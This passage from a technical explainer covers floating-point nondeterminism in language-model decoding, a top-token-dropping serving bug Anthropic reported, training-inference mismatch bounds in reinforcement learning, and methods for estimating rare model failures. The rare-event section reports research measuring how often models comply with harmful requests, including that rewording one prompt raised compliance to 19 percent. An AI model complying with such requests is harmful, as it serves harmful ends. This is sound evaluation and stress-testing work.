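Before it produces probabilities, a model computes a score called a logit for each token. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logit, so the margin between the top two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For "all" and "the" it is ln(0.44/0.33) = 0.29. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state exactly when a change in the logits z changes the choice. Some other token v has to gain more on the top token than the gap between them:

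Δz(v) − Δz(top) > z(top) − z(v)

If no logit changes by more than η, no token can gain more than 2η on another. The choice is therefore safe whenever

2η < margin

In Copy A, "the" gains 0.52 relative to "all", more than the original margin of 0.29, so greedy decoding switches to "the". In Copy B, "the" loses 1.25 relative to "all", so greedy decoding still picks "all", by a wider margin.

### Rounding differences

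The smallest changes in practice come from rounding. Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 covers a wider range of values but rounds about eight times as coarsely. With greedy decoding, 49 to 100 percent of outputs differed between the formats, depending on the model and task.

For TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), 59 of 100 GSM8K answers differed. At the first difference, BF16 had rounded the top two logits to the same value in 30 of the 59 cases, so the median margin between them was zero. At comparable positions in the answers that agreed, the median margin was 5.9. The rounding error inside the network was about the same in both groups, so whether it changed the token depended on the margin.

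Recomputing the logits with 32-bit arithmetic at steps where the margin was below 0.001, about one step in 100, raised the number of identical answers from 41 to 63. Recomputing at every step raised it only to 60, because this also changed some choices that had agreed before.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested each number format in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Across these settings, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave differing answers to more than 90 percent of the MATH500 problems in BF16 and to 2.2 percent in 32-bit arithmetic.

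In one setting, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, both were at about 46.65 percent, with "have" just ahead. The two logits in the first setting differ by 0.125, which is exactly the spacing between BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step explains the change. Two tokens can therefore switch order even when their probabilities differ by about six percentage points.

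The paper's abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Its tables show that both figures are standard deviations over the 12 settings, so the best and worst settings differ by more. The accuracy figure, 9.15 percentage points, comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For a standard deviation that large, the best and worst settings must differ by at least six problems, or 20 points. But this is an extreme case, with about the standard deviation expected if a coin toss decided whether each problem was solved. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 point.

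Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to parallel calculations that add numbers in varying orders. According to Thinking Machines, repeating the same calculation on a graphics processor gives the same bits every time, so the main source of variation for a user of a shared server is the batch size, which depends on how many other people are sending requests. Making the arithmetic independent of batch size increased the time for a test job with Qwen3-8B from 26 to 42 seconds.

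A split between two greedy outputs often does no harm. Du and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in BF16 and FP16 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The two programs matched token for token on only 26 percent of problems, but both passed or both failed the tests on 98 percent. On GSM8K, the same model solved 27 of 100 problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, yet 9 were right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. A Llama model that solved 66 percent of the problems switched between right and wrong on only 2 percent. Near-ties can affect more than style, since digits were eight times as common among the switched tokens as in the text overall.

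### How long two models can agree

For models that sample, the counterpart of an unchanged greedy choice is the expected acceptance rate, the average overlap between the two models' distributions. Helcig and colleagues took the idea from speculative decoding, in which one model proposes a token and another accepts or rejects it. Suppose a copy with probabilities q proposes token x. The reference, with probabilities p, accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws from the tokens to which it gives more probability than the copy does. The result follows the reference's distribution exactly, and the two models write the same token with probability

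Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − total variation

Copy A proposes "the" with probability 0.43, and the reference accepts that proposal 77 percent of the time. The reference accepts every other proposal, so the two agree 90 percent of the time, the highest rate that any coordination allows. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, Copy A writes "the" and the reference writes "all".

To agree on a whole text this way, the models have to agree at every step, so the chance is a product:

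P(same text) = (1 − TV₁)(1 − TV₂) … (1 − TVₙ)

If the overlap is 0.99 at every step, the chance falls to one half after 69 tokens, 37 percent after 100 and 0.004 percent after 1,000. Real overlaps vary from step to step, and a single overlap near zero brings the product close to zero, however high the average is.

A copy can be useful even if its text differs from the original's. Helcig and colleagues tested two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.3-70B with acceptance rates of 0.954 and 0.962. At a constant rate of 0.954, the chance that a copy still agrees with the original falls to about one half after 15 tokens, yet these copies kept 99.9 and 99.5 percent of the original's average benchmark score. A lower acceptance rate can still come with longer outputs, which benchmark scores don't show. Two copies of Qwen3-8B that nearly kept its scores generated 2.2 and 2.9 percent more reasoning tokens on GSM8K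 than the original, while a copy built for an acceptance rate of about 0.99 generated no more than the original.

The leak barely affects the acceptance rate, which is 0.9999 for the leaking copy. A copy at the threshold of 0.99 could in principle put 1 percent of its probability on nonsense, or about 100 tokens in a 10,000-token output. Helcig and colleagues count it as an advantage that near-zero probabilities can't dominate the measure. This makes it steadier than KL divergence, but a nonsense word affects it as much as a synonym with the same probability.

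### When the software drops the top token

These measures compare the probabilities that models compute, so they can't detect a fault in the software that picks a token from those probabilities. Anthropic found such a fault in December 2024, when its servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, had converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the software then ranked different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could disappear from the list of candidates.

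Anthropic's engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the selection code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear.

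Dropping the top token does the most damage where the model is most certain. If the software drops "all" from the example, the model writes "the", "your" or "that", and the sentence still makes sense. If it drops a digit that the model gave a probability of 0.999, every remaining choice is probably wrong. At such positions, losing the top token once in 10,000 steps does as much harm as the 0.01 percent leak, even though the KL divergence of the model's own distribution from the reference is zero.

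Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, checks some outputs by hand and tries the new version on a small group of servers. These checks missed the decline in quality. In its post, the company cites noisy tests, Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls that kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the problem occurred. The post gives no figures for how often the software dropped a token or how many answers this spoiled.

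Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly slower method of finding the top tokens, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. At temperature 0, the software can also check each token it writes against the token to which the model gave the highest probability. Any mismatch that is not a tie reveals a fault.

### Testing more than one setting

A copy can pass every test at one decoding setting and fail at another. The table shows the leaking copy at several settings, assuming that one sensible token has 99.99 percent of the probability and 100,000 nonsense tokens share the rest equally. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them so that they sum to 1. Truncation comes after this step.

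| Setting | Nonsense per token | 10,000-token outputs with nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.00006% | 0.6% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.01% | 63% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.999 | 0 | 0% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 0.32% | Almost 100% |
| Temperature 1.2, top-p 0.999 | 0.22% | Almost 100% |

A test with greedy decoding would show no difference between the copy and the reference. A test at temperature 1 with a top-p cut-off of 0.999 would also reveal no problem. At temperature 1.2, however, the same cut-off lets most of the nonsense through, because the sensible token alone no longer has 99.9 percent of the probability.

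Copy A is closer to the reference when both copies sample from their full distributions, but under greedy choice only Copy B picks the same token as the reference. Sampling at a low temperature is close to greedy choice, since a temperature of 0.1 multiplies every difference between logits by ten.

A worst-case analysis measures the failure rate at each plausible user or server setting and reports the highest. It can expose a leak that greedy decoding hides, a near-tie that sampling masks, or a correct token that only truncation removes. If the settings include batch size and hardware, it may also find faults like Anthropic's. A low worst-case rate means that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice among the settings tested, but it doesn't cover other settings or prompts.

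The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If the true failure rate is 5 percent at each of 20 settings and the tester generates 100 outputs at each, the highest measured rate will typically be about 9 percent by chance alone. The tester therefore has to retest that setting on new outputs before concluding that it causes more failures.

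## Worst-case bounds for two models that disagree at a few tokens

Researchers have studied the maximum divergence most exactly in reinforcement learning. A checker scores the model's answers, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely. To save time, one program generates the answers and another, with slightly different arithmetic, computes the updates. The generating program corresponds to the reference, and the training program to the copy. The gap between their probabilities widens if the training program makes several updates from one batch of answers, because its weights then differ from the ones that generated the batch.

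### Jumps in mixture-of-experts models

At each layer, a mixture-of-experts model scores its sub-networks, called experts, and uses only the few with the highest scores. A rounding difference can therefore change which of two nearly tied experts gets the last place. In Li and colleagues' example, the token has probability 0.9 in the generating program and 0.001 in the training program.

Training programs often correct for the mismatch by weighting each token by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. Li and colleagues say this ratio is about 900 in their example, but by their own definition it is about 0.001. For the ratio to be 900, the probabilities would have to be reversed, with 0.001 in the generating program and 0.9 in the training program. The model would write such a token only once in 1,000 opportunities, but the token would then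 get 900 times the normal weight.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gaps that occur in practice. They used both programs to score about 12 million tokens for each of two models, a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. They expressed each gap as a difference in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 differ by 9.1.

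| Gap in log-odds | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Maximum | 2.13 | 19.38 |

The dense model's largest gap would lower a probability of 0.9 only to 0.52. Jumps as large as the one in the example are possible in the mixture-of-experts model, but they must be very rare, since only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 2. A large gap in log-odds can also be harmless. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the gap is 6.9, but only 0.1 percent of the total probability has moved.

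Swapped experts are common and usually do little harm. Yu and colleagues found that the two programs chose the same experts at all 24 layers for only 8 percent of the positions examined. Log-probabilities shifted by more than 0.5 in 4.5 percent of cases where all the experts matched, 10.4 percent where at least one layer differed, and 18.5 percent where seven or more did. In the dense model, shifts this large occurred in 0.003 percent of cases. Swaps at the current token therefore explain only part of the difference between the models, though swaps at earlier tokens may explain more of it.

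*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording which experts the generating program used and making the training program use the same ones. *Relax* (2026) reports that this reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities for Qwen3-30B-A3B by only about 38 percent.

### Why the classical bound grows with the square of length

The training program has to estimate how much an update would raise the expected reward, but all its answers come from the generating program. In principle, it could weight each answer by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer, which is the product of the token ratios ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T. Over thousands of tokens this product varies too wildly to be useful, so the usual method adds up the individual changes instead:

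estimated gain = E[ R Σₜ (ρₜ − 1) ]

R is the reward, between 0 and 1, and E is the average over generated answers. If an answer has two tokens with ratios 1 + a and 1 + b, the product of the ratios minus 1 is a + b + ab, and the estimate leaves out ab. An answer of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 such pairs, so the error can grow with the square of the length. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that the approximation is more likely to fail in mixture-of-experts models, because swapped experts widen the gap between the programs.

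To turn this into a bound, let ε be the maximum total variation and δ the maximum KL divergence at a single token, both over all possible contexts. Li and colleagues' derivation has three steps:

- Replacing the generating program's choice at token t with the training program's changes the expected reward by at most 2ε.
- The estimate measures this change on text from the generating program, but the updated model will continue its own text. The total variation between the two kinds of preceding text is at most (t − 1)ε.
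- Averaging the change over one kind of text instead of the other therefore makes a difference of at most 2 × 2ε × (t − 1)ε.

Adding this up over all tokens and applying Pinsker's inequality, ε² ≤ δ/2, gives

error ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε² ≤ T(T − 1)δ

For 4,096 tokens and a maximum divergence of 0.0001 nats, the bound is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or about 1,677. The maximum reward is 1, so this bound is useless. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens for a reason similar to the one in imitation learning, where an early mistake can affect every later step.

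### Tighter bounds that still exceed the maximum reward

Li and colleagues derive several tighter bounds and compare them for 4,096 tokens. The KL values in the table assume a maximum of 0.0001 nats at any token and a total of 0.01 nats over the whole answer. The last column also assumes a total variation of at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 between whole answers.

| Bound | Growth with length | KL only | With total variation |
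|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Coupling | T | 114 | 80 |
| Pinsker-marginal | T^1.5 | 35 | 25 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The coupling bound adds the fact that the total variation between the two kinds of preceding text can't exceed 1. The Pinsker-marginal bound applies Pinsker's inequality to all the preceding text at once, so the difference grows with the square root of t − 1. The mixed bound uses K, the total KL divergence over the answer:

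2T√(δK) = 2 × 4,096 × √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 8.2

Another bound, called adaptive, replaces one of the maxima with the average total variation at each position. It is tighter than the Pinsker-marginal bound when only a few positions diverge, and at worst equals it.

Li and colleagues describe the improvement as 409-fold, but that figure compares 1,677 from one column with 4.1 from the other. Within either column, the improvement is about 205-fold.

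They call this the first non-vacuous guarantee for long answers: if the estimated gain exceeds the bound, the update must raise the expected reward. But the bounds of 8.2 and 4.1 are still larger than the maximum reward of 1. Their constants are also twice as large as necessary, because with rewards between 0 and 1, a total variation of ε can change the expected reward by at most ε, not 2ε. Halving the bounds gives 4.1 and 2.0, which still exceed the maximum reward.

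The assumptions behind the table already imply a much tighter bound. If the total variation between whole answers is 0.05, the expected reward can change by at most 0.05 in either direction, so an error bound of 2.0 doesn't help determine whether a gain that small is real.

For the bound to be useful, it should be smaller than the largest possible gain. By Pinsker's inequality that gain is at most √(K/2), while the halved mixed bound is T√(δK). Both are proportional to √K, so reducing the total divergence doesn't help. The bound is smaller only if

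δ < 1 / (2T²)

which is 0.00000003 nats for 4,096 tokens. The Pinsker-marginal bound needs a similarly small value. Ordinary rounding produces far larger divergences. The maximum of 0.012 nats between llama.cpp's two 16-bit versions of Llama 3 8B is about 400,000 times this limit.

Li and colleagues also say that every bound depends on the maximum over all contexts. They prove that an average can't limit that maximum, but an average can still limit the error. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that the error is at most four times the expected sum of the token-level total variations. With the KL values from the table, this gives an error of at most 18, which is looser than the mixed bound but doesn't involve a maximum.

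### Discarding whole answers

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust Region Masking, computes the KL divergence at every token of an answer and leaves the whole answer out of the update if any value exceeds a threshold. They argue that leaving out only the bad token would not restore the guarantee, because the two programs would still disagree there. However, the programs would also still disagree there after the whole answer is discarded.

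The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model can reach. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method has nothing to discard when this condition holds, so if it discards even one answer, the condition is false and the bound doesn't apply.

A passing answer shows only that the divergence was small at the tokens in that answer. If a bad context comes up in one answer in 10,000, about 95 percent of batches of 512 answers will not contain it. Li and colleagues suggest checking that more than 70 percent of answers pass, but a single failure disproves the condition. They also prove a guarantee that doesn't need the condition, in which the required gain increases with the share of discarded answers. If the method discards 5 percent, the estimated gain must exceed 5 percentage points plus the other error terms.

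Discarding answers may still make training more stable, because it removes the ones with extreme ratios. In the experiments described earlier, a threshold of 0.05 nats on the maximum kept the training of Qwen3-8B-Base stable, while the standard method of clipping ratios made the instability worse. The theory doesn't explain this result, because that threshold is 500 times the maximum assumed in the table and would raise the mixed bound from 8.2 to 183 even if the total divergence stayed at 0.01 nats. The experiment also didn't test routing jumps, because Qwen3-8B-Base is a dense model.

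Longer answers are more likely to fail the test because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If each token independently has a 0.0001 chance of exceeding it, only 19 percent of 16,384-token answers pass. The model then learns mostly from short answers, which is a problem if hard questions need long ones.

Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length. The simplest one averages |ρ − 1| over the answer and discards the answer if the average exceeds a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. But a single token with a ratio of 900 adds only 0.09 to the average of a 10,000-token answer, so the answer could still pass a threshold of 0.10.

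### Leaving out single tokens

The standard training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), ignores a token if its ratio is outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 and the update would push it further out. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how far a distribution has moved. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, although only 0.1 percent of the probability has moved. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is within the range, although 19 percent has moved.

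The DPPO method replaces the ratio with a divergence. It leaves out a token only if the divergence at that token exceeds a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further from its value in the generating program. In the simplest version, the divergence is the absolute change in the generated token's probability.

Qi and colleagues also looked for the tokens that cause training to collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100 percent accuracy. Training collapsed without a limit on the updates. It became stable when they left out only those tokens in poorly scored answers that had fallen in probability by at least 0.5. These tokens accounted for at most 0.5 percent of the updates. Leaving out only those that had fallen by at least 0.8 did not prevent the collapse.

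This is good evidence that a small share of tokens can ruin a training run, because leaving them out fixed the problem. But 0.5 percent is one token in 200, so this failure was not caused by a single token in thousands. The limit also had to use the generating program's probabilities. Recomputing the starting probabilities with the training program hides the mismatch between the two programs, and training collapsed again when the researchers did this.

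Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, improve the rule for direction. An update that raises one token's probability also changes the probabilities of the others, so it can bring the whole distribution closer to the generating program's even while the written token moves away. If the generating program gives the tokens probabilities p, the training program gives them q and the model wrote token x, a small update that makes x more likely changes the KL divergence in proportion to

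q(x) − p(x) + Σᵥ q(v)[p(v) − q(v)]

DPPO considers only the sign of q(x) − p(x). Suppose the generating program gives three tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and the training program gives them 0.11, 0.79 and 0.10. If the first token appears in a good answer, the update moves its probability further from 0.10, so DPPO would leave the update out. But the formula gives −0.12, because the update takes probability from the second token, which is much too likely, and gives some of it to the third, which is too unlikely. The new rule would therefore keep the update.

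The two rules rarely disagree. Across 61 trials, an average of 1,435 tokens per trial exceeded the threshold, and the rules disagreed on about 82 of them. The divergence later increased for 34.2 percent of the disputed tokens that the new rule kept and 36.9 percent of those that the old rule kept. The new rule did better in 38 of the 61 trials, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues report higher accuracy with the new rule in all four of their training settings, but this small token-level difference is a weak explanation for those gains.

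The results for divergence limits in general are clearer. In two runs with a mixture-of-experts model that used 8-bit arithmetic, which widens the mismatch, training with clipped ratios collapsed, while DPPO and the new rule remained stable.

### A budget for each prefix

A limit on single tokens allows every token to reach the threshold, so the differences can add up. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add a limit on the total so far. Their method, CPPO, gives each position a weight w that falls from 1 at the start of the answer to 0.8 at the end, because an early change affects more of the text. If D is the total variation at a token, an update that would increase the difference must satisfy

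wₜDₜ ≤ min( δ, δ + b Σ wⱼ − Σ wⱼDⱼ )

where the sums cover the earlier tokens, δ is now a threshold on total variation and b is the average that the budget allows. Suppose δ is 0.2, b is 0.02 and the weights are close to 1. If the first 100 tokens have an average total variation of 0.01, the next token can have up to 0.2. If their average is 0.021, they have overspent the budget by 0.1, and the next token can have only 0.1.

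Mao and colleagues prove that the budget tightens the classical bound by replacing one factor of the token threshold with the smaller average. But the tighter bound still grows with the square of the length. With these settings, it is about 2.6 million for a 16,000-token answer, so the case for the method depends on experiments. In most of those experiments, the budget could also double for answers with larger divergences, which weakens the budget where a strict limit would matter most.

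### How the rules compare in training

Mao and colleagues trained four models with each rule and tested them on 90 AIME problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Rule | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped ratios | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Discard answers by maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Discard answers by mean | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
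| Leave out tokens (DPPO) | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Prefix budget (CPPO) | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Discarding answers by their maximum did worst on the 30-billion-parameter model, the only mixture of experts in the table, where it scored less than half as much as discarding by the mean. This is probably because too few answers passed. In Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, about one token in 1,000 had a log-odds gap above 2. For a token with a probability of 0.5, such a gap means a KL divergence of at least 0.43 nats, far above the threshold of 0.05. If the 30-billion-parameter model behaves similarly, a 10,000-token answer would contain about ten tokens with gaps this large, and almost no long answers would pass. A threshold chosen for mixture-of-experts models might have done better.

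The prefix budget scored highest on all four models. On the largest, it beat DPPO by 5.6 points, equivalent to five more problems out of 90. Each method's score comes from its best checkpoint on these same problems, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Mao and colleagues used the same pair of KL thresholds either to discard whole answers or as a prefix budget. Discarding whole answers did about as well as DPPO, and the prefix budget did better. This suggests that the gain comes from keeping the good parts of an answer and limiting accumulated differences, not just from a better choice of threshold.

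Yu and colleagues keep every token but limit its weight to at most 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the probability the training program gives the token. For the token that jumps from 0.001 to 0.9, the limit is 1.23, while the exact ratio is 900. A small mixture-of-experts model averaged 34.8 percent on five mathematics benchmarks with this cap, 32.5 with the exact ratios and 31.0 without any correction. Discarding whole answers according to the product of their ratios gave 31.2, and switching to the more precise 16-bit format FP16 gave 31.0. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the cap raised the average only from 68.3 to 69.9 percent.

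## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a tester generates n outputs and finds no failures. If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

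Showing that at most 1 percent of 10,000-token outputs fail takes about 300 outputs without a failure, or 3 million tokens. Showing that at most one in a million fail takes 3 million such outputs, or 30 billion tokens. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 to 1.6 percent. Even a copy with a true failure rate of only 0.5 percent will have at least one failure in 300 outputs 78 percent of the time.

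Medical researchers use the same rule for rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not prove a treatment safe, and recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for them. If an automatic checker catches only 80 percent of failures and finds none in 300 outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.25 percent.

### Why tokens are not independent trials

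Bad tokens tend to occur together, so treating each token as a separate trial can make the estimated limit on their frequency far too low. Suppose outputs average 10,000 tokens, and one output in 200 gets stuck in a loop and contains 1,000 bad tokens. One token in 2,000 is then bad, yet 22 percent of tests with 300 outputs include no such output. A tester who saw no bad tokens in those 300 outputs and counted them as 3 million trials would claim with 95 percent confidence that at most one token in a million is bad, a limit 500 times too low.

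Counting total tokens also ignores the length of each output. A test with 3,000 clean outputs of 1,000 tokens each covers 3 million tokens too, but provides no evidence about failures that begin after the 1,000th token.

Outputs can also depend on each other. If a tester generates ten outputs for each of 30 prompts, and one prompt in 50 always leads to failure, the test has a 55 percent chance of including no such prompt. It is safer to generate one output for each of 300 prompts, drawn at random from real use.

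### Adding up the probabilities of known bad tokens

A tester who can list the bad tokens in advance needs far fewer outputs, because the next-token distribution includes their probabilities even when the model doesn't write them. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use this to calculate the chance that a given token v appears anywhere in an output:

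P(v appears) = E[ Σₜ p(v|cₜ) ]

Here cₜ is the text before position t, E is the average over the model's own outputs, and the sum covers only positions where v has not yet appeared.

In the leak example, the nonsense tokens together add 0.0001 at every position, so a single output reveals the problem even if it contains no nonsense. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to estimate a probability of one in a billion with a standard error of 10 percent. Yang and colleagues used the formula to estimate the rarest events in their tests, which had probabilities of about one in a billion, with standard errors of 0.7 and 1.3 percent.

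The formula only works for tokens that are always wrong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A list of such tokens would not include 7, which is a correct factor of 1,092 but is wrong if it replaces the 3 in the factorisation.

### Sampling from an altered model

For other failures, a tester can generate outputs from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request. If the tested model writes an output y with probability P(y), the altered model writes it with probability A(y), and h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N altered outputs is

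estimate = (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ) P(yᵢ) / A(yᵢ)

The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the tested model can.

Suppose a model writes a wrong file name in one output in 100,000, and the altered version does so in one output in 10. Among 1,000 altered outputs, about 100 have the wrong name. If the ratio P/A is the same for all 100, it is 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is 9.5 percent of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would need about 11 million outputs to be as precise.

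Suppose the model also uses the wrong units in nine outputs in 100,000, but the altered model never does. The true failure rate is then 0.0001, but the estimate is still 0.00001, ten times too low, with the same small standard error. Nothing in the 1,000 outputs shows that the estimate is wrong.

Giving the second failure a tiny probability in the altered model doesn't help much. If the altered model uses the wrong units once in ten million outputs, the ratio for such an output is 0.00009/0.0000001 = 900. About 9,999 tests in 10,000 would contain no unit error and give an estimate of 0.00001. The remaining test would give an estimate of about 0.9.

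Yang and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the estimate, here divided by the square of the true failure rate:

relative variance = (1 − r + χ²) / (rN)

The share of the altered model's outputs that fail is r, and χ² measures how unevenly that model covers the different failures. In the first example, χ² is zero. In the last example, it is about 810,000. The standard error there is 90 times the true failure rate, although almost every test would look precise. A tester can't reliably measure χ² from the samples, because most of it comes from failures that the altered model almost never writes.

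Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent. Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. It could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 outputs, but the comparison with direct sampling is weak at that rate because 10,000 direct samples contain only one failure on average.

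Each estimate also applies to only one prompt. For one request to the model Phi-4, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the estimated rate from about one in a million to 19 percent. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of failure. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length.

P/A becomes unstable for long outputs, as whole-answer ratios do in reinforcement learning. If every token contributes a factor of 1.05, the ratio is 11 after 50 tokens and more than 10²¹ after 1,000. Yang and colleagues tested their version of importance sampling on outputs of at most 50 tokens. Some tokens appeared in only one in 10 million to one in 100 million of GPT-2's outputs of that length. For these, about 1,100 samples were enough to put 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while direct sampling would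 have needed 92 million. Importance sampling took about 950 times less computation, including the work of making the altered model. For a sequence of three common words that appeared in one output in 390, however, direct sampling took 59 times less computation.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

Another approach generates text only with the tested model but devotes more of the computation to unfinished outputs that look risky. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start with many unfinished outputs of equal weight. At intervals, they group the outputs by apparent risk, copy outputs in small groups and drop some from large groups. They adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the outputs that end in failure.

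For example, 1,000 unfinished outputs start with a weight of 0.001 each. If 10 of them look risky, those 10 have a total weight of 0.01. Copying them until there are 500 splits that total evenly, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If 5 of the 500 end in failure and no other output does, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001.

This estimate is right on average with any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it useless. In a test on toxic stories written by a small model, 91 percent of runs with random groups found no failure. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling for a failure with a probability of 0.0000124. Even with that grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the failure rate.

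Because the outputs come from the tested model, the tester can reuse them if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition after the runs, two methods that sample from altered distributions gave estimates about 60 percent too low, while three of the four versions of the weighted method were within about 2 percent of the true rate. In another test, one of the altered-distribution methods found no failures in any of its five runs, so its estimate was zero when the true rate was 0.25 percent. The rule of three does not apply here because that method's outputs are not ordinary samples from the tested model.

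*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also moves towards rare outputs in small steps, but by repeatedly changing parts of an output. Yang and colleagues found this method accurate for moderately rare events, but it never reached events rarer than about one in 100,000.

Stages can also help when the failure depends on the prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use sequential Monte Carlo to estimate how often random prompts make a model write far too much. They start with 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers. Small random changes to these give 900 more prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the 100. They repeat this until enough answers reach the target length. Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1, so with m stages, including the first,

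estimate = 0.1^(m−1) × (failures in the last stage / 1,000)

For Qwen3-14B, the longest tenth of the first set of answers had at least 330 tokens, and the longest tenth of the second set had at least 562. In the third set, 39.4 percent reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394 = 0.00394. It took 2,800 answers, and sampling that many directly would have found about 11 that reached the target, so the method gained little here. It helps more with rarer failures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a target of 6,000 tokens, the estimate was 0.000233 from 3,700 answers, and sampling that many directly would have found fewer than one on average.

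These rates are for prompts that are random strings of 40 tokens, so they do not describe ordinary use. Changing the random source altered some estimates nearly 60-fold. The method agreed with direct sampling in all four settings where Eshra and colleagues compared the two, but they did not check the method on much rarer failures.

Sequential Monte Carlo also needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. Length rises gradually, but a program that opens "result.csv" instead of "results.csv" has no halfway stage. The probability the model gives the wrong token could serve as the score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly multiplies probabilities across stages to estimate how often a chosen token becomes a model's top choice, for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

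### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A tester can also measure failure probabilities on a small set of prompts and extrapolate to a larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above s is roughly a straight line, as + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The riskiest of n prompts should then have a score of about

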